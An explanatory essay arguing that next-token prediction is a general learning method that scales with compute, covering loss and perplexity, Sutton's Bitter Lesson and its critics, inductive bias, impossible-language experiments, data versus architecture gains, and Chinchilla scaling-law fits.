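# Next-token prediction on text as a general learning method that scales with compute

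## The training objective and Sutton's bitter lesson

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers first set by training it on next-token prediction. A computer feeds the network an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities at each point with the token that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The GPT, Claude and Llama models all start out this way.

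Models trained to predict the next token learn to translate, do arithmetic and write programs, although the training objective specifies none of these tasks. One explanation draws on Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that in the long run, general methods that can use more and more computation outperform methods built on researchers' own expertise. People who apply the essay to language models hold that next-token prediction is such a general method, because it assumes little about language or the world and improves as developers increase the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used in training.

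### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

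For each position in a text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

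Training then needs a measure of how good those probabilities were. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text of T tokens is the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Suppose a story about a ship continues with three tokens, and the model gave each one the following probability just before it appeared.

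| Token that came next | Probability from the model | Loss in bits (logarithm to base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.5 | 1 |
| the | 0.25 | 2 |
| harbour | 0.125 | 3 |

The total is 6 bits and the mean is 2 bits per token. Perplexity, the other common measure, is 2 raised to the power of the mean, which here is 4. This means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced four equally probable tokens each time. The model gave the three tokens in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64, or 2⁻⁶, which corresponds to the total of 6 bits. If further training raised the probability of "harbour" to 0.25, the total would fall to 5 bits and the perplexity to about 3.2.

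Engineers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the same mean as 1.39 in a unit called the nat. The perplexity is still 4, because e to the power of 1.39 is also 4. Some developers call the loss log-perplexity, since it is the logarithm of the perplexity. A loss or perplexity is meaningful only for a particular text and tokenizer. The same model will have a lower loss on repetitive code than on poetry, and a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises this as an obstacle to comparing companies' models by their loss.

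A model reaches the lowest possible loss by giving each possible next token a probability equal to how often it follows the context in the training text. Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase three times in four, and "coffee" follows it one time in four. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. One that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.94 bits, and one that is certain of "tea" has an infinite loss the first time "coffee" appears. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the objective in this sense as matching the empirical distribution of the data. The loss cannot reach zero because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, though nobody knows how much.

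Counting how often each word follows a given phrase would give the next word's probabilities if every phrase occurred often enough. This works for sequences of two or three words, and a model built on such counts, called an n-gram model, can spell and string plausible words together. But a passage of twenty words almost never occurs twice. To assign a good probability to the twenty-first word, the network has to draw on what different passages have in common, and most of the argument about next-token prediction is about what it must learn in order to do that.

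### From raw text to a finished model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in its corpus. Researchers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label them. At every position the network receives the true preceding text, even if its own predictions were different, which is called teacher forcing. An algorithm called gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The corpus comes mainly from the web, with more carefully chosen material such as books and Wikipedia, and developers remove duplicate pages and boilerplate. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

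Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each new token depends on the ones before it. This is enough to answer many questions. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a marker for an answer, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is probable after that, because the web contains many questions followed by their answers. But a base model does not reliably respond helpfully, and it may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

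Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on examples of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, they train the model to produce responses that people, or another model, chose over rejected ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. For years pretraining used by far the most compute, but this may have changed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he based this on Twitter posts.

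The network is nearly always a transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes how much weight each position should give to each earlier position, then blends the earlier positions' vectors using those weights. A small network then transforms each blended vector. The top layer produces the scores for the next token. Because each prediction depends only on the text before it, the computer can make and score predictions for all positions in a passage at once, which suits hardware that does many calculations in parallel.

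### What Sutton argued

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers have worked as though the computing power available to them would stay the same, in which case adding human knowledge is nearly the only way to improve a system. But computation becomes appreciably cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and methods that can use more of it then overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

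Sutton supports this with four examples from AI research. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Some of those researchers objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant, or worse, once others combined search at scale with learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

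DARPA, the American defence research agency, backed a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used much more computation beat them. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once searched images for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed features. Neural networks that assume only convolution (passing the same small filter over every part of the image) and a few kinds of invariance replaced these methods.

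Language models came out of speech recognition. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" and developed n-gram models while working on speech recognition between 1975 and 1985. The study of written language then took a similar course. Programs that parsed sentences into grammatical structures were once crucial for extracting meaning from text, but researchers now use these structures mostly to examine what language models have learned and to study language itself.

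Sutton sees the same four steps in all these cases. Researchers first build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. Finally, the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning, the two methods that Sutton writes "seem to scale arbitrarily". With more computation, search can examine more possibilities before settling on one, and learning can adjust more parameters on more data. Either can improve results without a new idea about the subject.

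Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries. All of these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He thinks researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity, so that an AI system can discover things as people do rather than merely contain what they have already discovered.

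The history of computer chess fits Sutton's argument less neatly than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, in notes that he describes as rough and by a non-expert, points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, combined search with expert knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and this mattered greatly in the second game against Kasparov. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without such features, which fits Sutton's pattern. But Nielsen guesses, and says he has no evidence for it, that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also objects that Sutton's claim depends on the word "ultimately", which could mean five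 years or a hundred.

Nielsen adds counterexamples. Programmers write operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and in factoring large integers, human insight into algorithms has brought far more progress than faster machines. Some problems in particle physics were almost hopeless for deep learning until researchers built the relevant symmetries into the network. Sutton chose his four examples and did not count the exceptions, so his essay is better evidence for a tendency, strongest where people cannot write down what they know, than for a law. Language is a good candidate for this tendency because nobody has written down all the rules people use to produce and understand it.

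Sutton's essay implies two tests for a method, which are how little domain knowledge it builds in and whether more compute keeps improving it. The methods Sutton had in mind pass both. Deep Blue got stronger with faster hardware, but it relied on thousands of hand-made judgements about chess. An n-gram model builds in hardly any knowledge of language, but more compute does not enable it to use context beyond its window of a few words.

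The knowledge test is hard to apply to language models because their training text is itself a record of human knowledge. In 2019, Sutton objected to researchers deliberately building their knowledge into systems. If only that kind of knowledge counts, a network that learns grammar and geography from web pages passes the test. If knowledge learned from data also counts, next-token prediction depends on human knowledge more than any chess program did.

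### The argument in five premises

The case for next-token prediction as a general method that scales with compute runs as follows.

1. The method assumes little. It needs text and a general-purpose network, and its designers build in almost nothing about grammar, facts or reasoning.
2. Compute reliably lowers its loss.
3. Lower loss means better compression of the text, and hence more regularities found, a regularity being any pattern that makes one part of the text predictable from another.
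4. Those regularities include the world that the text describes and the people who wrote it.
5. What the model learns can be of use on tasks for which nobody trained it.

Premises 1 and 2 are Sutton's tests. Someone could accept both and still think the result is only an excellent predictor of text, so getting from prediction to general ability requires premises 3 to 5. Those three are also harder to check, because a developer can measure the loss directly but has to find some other way to tell what a network has learned in lowering it.

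Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave one of the fullest early statements of the case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which discusses GPT-3, the model OpenAI announced in May of that year. In what he called the pretraining thesis, he argued that people's writing constantly relies on logic, causality, the permanence of objects and history without spelling them out. A model in training first learns easy patterns, such as which letters are common, which strings are words, and which words often appear together. Its remaining errors then come from harder questions, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. To keep improving, the model has to get those right too.

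Branwen did not find this reasoning convincing by itself, and it reminded him of a magic trick. Many algorithms are universal in theory but useless in practice, and pretraining could have been one of them if it had needed more text than exists or impossibly large networks, or had used all its capacity to memorize surface detail. He changed his mind because GPT-3 worked and its loss was still falling with scale about as predicted from earlier measurements. His case therefore depends on experimental results, since showing that an ideal predictor of text would have to understand it does not show how well a real one will do.

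Sutskever has put the fourth premise most directly. In an earlier interview with Patel, in March 2023, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For text, this reality includes the writers' thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever held that a model could deduce all of these from predicting what they write. He did not specify how well a model must predict before it must have this understanding. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model can get most of them right with only a modest grasp of the people who wrote them.

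The most recent statement comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in the company's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor (equivalently, a predictor) on a large unstructured dataset, and then draws out the model's latent abilities through prompting and post-training. He links OpenAI's successive generations of models to their falling loss, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, and says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

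He also notes that loss is a flawed measure because it doesn't correspond to any task people care about for its own sake, and it misses advances outside pretraining. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, has drastically improved ability without changing the loss. Outsiders also cannot repeat Pachocki's measurements, which his own company made on its internal code. His figures support the claim that loss has fallen as ability has risen at OpenAI, but they cannot separate the effect of lower loss from that of other changes between models.

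The usual argument for the fifth premise is that next-token prediction is many tasks at once. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls it "massively multi-task learning" in lecture slides that go straight from the bitter lesson to the scaling of next-word prediction, which he dates from 2018. Predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about literature. A large corpus contains a huge number of these small exercises in no particular order, and a model lowers its loss by getting better at any of them.

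Sutton doubts the conclusion. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

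## How little the architecture assumes

The first premise is about inductive bias. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases, in Bayesian terms, as the assumptions a learner makes about the function it is looking for before it sees any data. These assumptions can come from the architecture or the training procedure.

### What a transformer builds in

A transformer assumes that its input is a sequence. Attention alone is barely sensitive to order, because it computes its weights from the contents of the vectors, so the same earlier tokens in a different order would give the same output. Engineers therefore add position encodings, numbers that mark each token's place. The network also applies the same parameters at every position, so what it learns about a phrase at the start of a passage also works at the end. Each position can draw directly on any earlier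 one.

Older systems assumed more. A grammar-based parser uses rules that linguists wrote or that a program estimated from sentences linguists had marked up by hand. In both cases people chose the categories, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, and the parser can only describe a sentence in those terms. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each. Information about a word 200 tokens back has to survive 200 updates, which favours recent words.

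Convolutional networks, the standard tool for images before transformers, build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes designing one as starting from a fully connected network, deleting most of the connections and forcing the rest to share weights. Transformers lack these constraints but can learn to behave as if they had them. The paper cites a finding that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do, because the way convolutional networks sample images in practice breaks the symmetry their designers intended.

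### Why a learner needs some bias

A learner with no bias could not generalise. Suppose it has to label four objects 0 or 1 and has seen the labels of three. If all sixteen possible labellings are equally likely, the fourth label is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever the first three were, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time. David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner scores 50% on examples it has not seen. People often cite the theorem as a reason to build a special learner for each kind of problem, which would count against any general method.

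Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that the theorem averages over all possible data sets, most of which are unlike real ones. They measure the complexity of a data set by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Very few possible data sets have short programs. Among bit strings of any given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. The theorem's average is therefore almost entirely over noise, which contains no pattern to learn. Real data sets compress well, so a learner that favours simple explanations can do well on many of them.

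A standard result makes this precise. For a model whose errors count as 0 or 1 on n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the number of bits in the shortest description of the function the model has learned. Take a million examples and δ = 1%. If 10,000 bits describe the function, its true error is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. If the function needs a million bits, the margin is 59 points and the guarantee is nearly worthless. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise well if what it has learned is simple. Tokens in a text are not independent examples, but Wilson cites versions of the bound that allow for this.

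Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction, which rules some solutions out. When fitting a curve to data points, for example, a restriction would allow only straight lines and gentle curves. Wilson instead used a fifteenth-degree polynomial, which can take very complicated shapes, and added a penalty that was larger for higher powers. It matched or beat plain second-degree and fifteenth-degree polynomials on every problem and amount of data he tried, because it used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data.

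Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in language models, using number sequences generated by simple formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex, most clearly in the largest version. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, so part of the preference comes from the architecture.

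Larger models therefore seem to have a stronger bias towards simplicity, and Wilson regards the reason as an open question. This suits a method that depends on scale, because nobody has to add the bias by hand. But Wilson co-wrote both papers, so they are closer to one line of research than to two independent confirmations. The bound also doesn't show how much text a model needs to find a simple solution, and the solutions that are simple for a transformer are not necessarily those with the shortest programs. Goldblum and colleagues note that because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, it cannot carry out many short algorithms and struggles with simple recursive problems.

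### Languages that people could not learn

A general preference for simplicity might still fit human language no better than any other orderly data. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a similar claim in 2023, writing that language models cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early transformer, from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text. Each training run was repeated five times.

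| Change to each English sentence | Perplexity compared with the unaltered pattern |
|---|---|
| Tokens in a new random order every time | Highest of all |
| Tokens in an order fixed by the sentence's length | Next highest |
| Tokens shuffled within windows of 3, 5 or 10 | Closer to English as the window shrinks |
| Tokens reversed, wholly or from a random point on | Somewhat higher |
| Singular or plural marker placed four tokens or words after the verb | Very slightly higher |

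The first row reveals little about the model, because no learner can predict a random order. The second row is better evidence. Anyone who knows the rule can undo that shuffle, so an ideal predictor would do as well as on English, but GPT-2 small did far worse. The last row shows that the bias is limited. The models learned to expect the marker four places after the verb, though not as well as when it came directly after the verb. Linguists often consider such counting rules impossible in human language.

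Kallini and colleagues suggest that the helpful bias is information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to appear close together. They attribute it to next-token prediction itself, and their main results held when they removed the position encodings.

Later studies give conflicting evidence on how far this goes. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared real languages with altered versions, and the real language was easier for GPT-2 in 28 of 54 comparisons, which is what chance would produce. In seven of nine languages, the real version was no easier than its full reversal. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), by contrast, GPT-2 small reached a loss of 0.83 on natural sentences and 1.81 on reversed ones, though with only one training run for each.

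*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) emphasises the impossible languages that models learned almost as easily as English, and concludes that models lack the prior assumptions infants have. Some of Kallini's co-authors reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a general learner can have biases that suit language, and that locality may be useful for many other tasks. The dispute is mainly about whether models resemble children. Premise 1 holds either way, because the strongest bias found in these experiments is a mild preference for local patterns, which is not specific to grammar.

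### Removing structure as compute grows

Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a Stanford CS25 lecture that how much bias designers should add depends on how much compute they have. He accepts Sutton's pattern, in which built-in structure helps at first and later holds a method back, but adds that a method with too little structure may need more compute than anyone yet has. He therefore recommends adding the structure that current compute requires and removing it later. Chung thinks researchers rarely remove it, because adding a clever component gets them a publication and taking one out does not.

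His example is the transformer itself. The original version, built for translation, had an encoder that read the input and a separate decoder that wrote the output. Most language models now have only a decoder. Chung identifies three assumptions in the older design:

- Input and output differ enough to need separate weights. This made sense for English and German, but in a conversation each reply becomes part of the next input.
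- The decoder should consult only the encoder's final layer. Chung saw no harm from this with 24 layers but doubts that it would work with many more.
- Input tokens should attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In 2018 this raised scores on a question-answering test by about 20 points, as he recalls. In later, larger models he found little difference.

Chung calls some of this evidence anecdotal. A decoder-only model also removes some of the encoder-decoder's constraints but adds another, because it stops every token from attending to later ones. This constraint is practical because the computer can store its work on earlier turns of a conversation and reuse it, whereas with two-way attention it would have to process the whole conversation again. The case for the modern design therefore rests partly on engineering convenience.

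### Model recipes against data

If Chung is right, cleverer network design should have mattered less than other kinds of progress. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton and Sutskever, and Jerry Han tested how much of the recent improvement in pretraining came from networks and how much from text. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one published model recipe (an architecture with its optimizer, initial weights and training schedule) and one public corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more heavily filtered collection.

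They then trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at each budget looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They could not compare losses across different corpora, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The efficiency gain of a newer recipe or corpus is the compute the older one needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the newer one needs.

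At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better model recipes a gain of 3.7 times. The two seemed largely independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about a third of that budget, a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Patel and Han nevertheless estimate a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, well below the 44 times expected if the compute savings multiplied (12.0 × 3.7).

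The small scale of Patel and Han's experiments is a serious limitation. They estimated compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that formula, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over three million times their largest budget. They point out that many architectural changes only help in large models or long contexts, where the changes keep training stable or prevent the hardware from running out of memory. In their view, such changes mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot measure. Data quality may also matter less at scale, because a large model has room for mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one.

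Patel and Han's ratio of about three to one is also uncertain because their 49-cell grid used one training run per cell, they could tune the learning rate only partly, and they extrapolated some of the gains. They measured it only in small models on easy English tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about 2022 to 2024 but found signs that new architectures and optimizers were beginning to contribute more.

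### Has human design moved into the data?

These results suggest an objection to premise 1. People may still be building their knowledge into language models, but through the training text instead of the network. Developers choose the tokenizer, which pages to discard, and how much code or mathematics to include, and these choices have large effects. The *DataComp-LM* project, which studies how to build training sets, produced a model that matched Llama 3 8B's average score on 53 language tasks with 6.6 times less compute, and attributed this to the design of its data set.

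The objection is stronger for material that developers commission, which does look like people teaching a machine one skill at a time. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, describes companies hiring specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, or lawyers to write realistic securities filings. It estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Much of this work is used in later stages of training, so the objection applies more to finished assistants than to pretraining.

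Choosing text differs from writing rules. A chess programmer who assigns a value to an open file gives the program knowledge of chess, but discarding spam doesn't teach a network grammar, which it still has to learn from the remaining text. Developers can also choose data by experiment. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on many data sets to test how well small runs predict which set will be best for a larger one. The filters for recent corpora include classifiers that learn which pages improve a model's performance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that automated researchers could do much of this work by running such tests. Choosing data then becomes a search that uses compute, as Sutton recommends.

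Even an automated search needs a target chosen by people. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. They think this is because such material does little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might well have reversed the result, so "better data" partly means data closer to what the developer decided to measure.

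Premise 1 is therefore sound as a claim about the network, which assumes very little about language, but weaker as a claim about the whole method. For Sutton's argument, it matters whether careful selection of text works like the hand-made chess features, which helped most when compute was scarce. Patel and Han suggest that large models can absorb poorer text, which would support the comparison, but their experiment was far too small to test this.

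## How compute is turned into lower loss

Premise 2 is that compute reliably lowers loss. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger network, to train on more text, or both. Either way, the developer needs enough data to make use of the compute. For many machine learning tasks, getting that data was the obstacle, because a person had to supply the right answer to every example.

### Text that supplies its own answers

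Translation programs of the 2010s learned from pairs of sentences, one in each language. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained a German-to-English program on 4.5 million pairs, about 130 million tokens in each language. When they increased the network's size along with the data, its error rate fell in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power −0.128. At that rate, doubling the number of pairs cuts the error by about 8.5%. Halving the error would take about 225 times as many pairs, or about a billion sentences, each with a human translation.

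Next-token prediction avoids this cost because its answers are the input text shifted by one token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). People still have to write the text, and developers pay to collect and filter it. According to Lockwood's *MAI-1*, Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as many as the German side of those translation pairs contains.

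### From learning curves to the Chinchilla formula

Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they trained networks on a small part of the data, then roughly doubled the amount repeatedly, searching for a suitable network at each size. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

In all four tasks the error followed a power law over a wide range, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same proportion. The exponents ran from −0.07 to −0.35, and nobody had predicted such small ones from theory. Better architectures lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make it fall faster, so each improvement was equivalent to multiplying the data by a fixed factor. On the translation curve, for example, cutting the error by 10% with a better architecture is equivalent to using about 2.3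 times the data. This fits Sutton's argument, because a better architecture lowers the error once while adding data keeps lowering it, though researchers can find many such improvements over the years.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that next-token loss fell as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of text and the compute. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. For a fixed compute budget, they recommended training very large networks on fairly modest amounts of text and stopping well before the loss levelled off. GPT-3, which followed a few months later, had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per weight.

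This advice turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and found that developers should double the amount of training text whenever they double the size of the network. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which made large networks with short runs look better than they were. DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The survey *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Chinchilla also outperformed GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion weights.

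Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. Researchers choose the values of E, A, a, B and b that bring the formula closest to the losses they measured.

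| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (125) |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293) |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The right-hand column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. DeepMind had not released its raw data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula to these runs, excluding five outliers.

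The refit showed that DeepMind's original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, which its other two methods of analysis supported. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants also give about 20. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the inconsistency came from a setting that made their fitting program stop too early. DeepMind's paper had also rounded b to 0.28, which by itself adds about 13% to the text term for a typical run.

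### What ten times the compute buys

Consider a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text. Its compute is about 6 × N × D, the estimate that Patel and Han used, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With the refitted constants, the loss is

1.817 + 482.01/(10⁹)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

To use ten times the compute while keeping the numbers of weights and training tokens in proportion, a developer multiplies both by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

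| Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 12.6 |
| 3.16 billion | 63.2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.239 | 0.233 | 2.29 | 9.9 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 8.4 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.24 and the next by only 0.16. Each removes about a third of the loss above E, so halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. These gains also depend on dividing the compute between a larger network and more text. If the whole first increase went into only one of them, the loss would fall only to 2.33.

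"Reliably" in premise 2 therefore means that more compute lowers loss predictably, but each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. This fits Sutton's argument as long as computation keeps getting cheaper or developers keep spending more on it.

### How far the formula can be trusted

All three models in the table lie within the range of DeepMind's data, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives as 57 million to 16 billion weights and 245 million to 318 billion tokens. In this range, the choice of constants hardly affects the predicted loss. DeepMind's original constants give 2.53 and 2.28 for the first two rows. The sets of constants differ much more in E, the lowest loss possible, because no run came close enough to it to measure it.

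The allocation rule has proved fairly robust in other checks. DeepMind's paper left some doubt about how many weights its models had, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of the counts that differed by up to 15.2%. The constants and the 20-to-1 ratio did not change meaningfully across the three versions.

The kind of text seemed to make a larger difference, but nearly all of that difference came from the faulty fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind's formula recommended 40 billion weights on its own web text, while another DeepMind method recommended 73 billion on C4, a public web corpus. The 40 billion figure came from the faulty fit, and the refitted constants recommend about 72 billion. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a later finding that developers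 with better text should use fewer tokens per weight.

The formula is less reliable for models trained on very many tokens per weight. DeepMind's runs almost all had 100 tokens per weight or fewer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained small models for far longer, and no version of the curve fitted the longest runs of its 150-million-weight model well. Developers now train small models this way because they are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per weight.

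The largest models are also far outside the measured range. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than a thousand times the compute of DeepMind's largest experiments. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, found that every curve-fitting choice it examined changed the result, and these differences grow when researchers extrapolate. There is also no settled theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it unclear why the loss follows a power law at all. Premise 2 is well measured, and it held when researchers trained Chinchilla beyond the range of the original runs, but nobody can derive how far it will extend.

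### OpenAI's published losses

Outsiders have the least data on the largest models, so OpenAI's release of its own losses in November 2026 was unusual. Pachocki reported how well the company's base models predict internal code that it had kept out of training. Microsoft then measured its MAI-Base-2 on the same code, with OpenAI's permission.

The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

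| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | New mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

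These losses are not comparable with those in the worked example because the test text and tokenizer differ. Pachocki chose code because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most. He warns that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training text.

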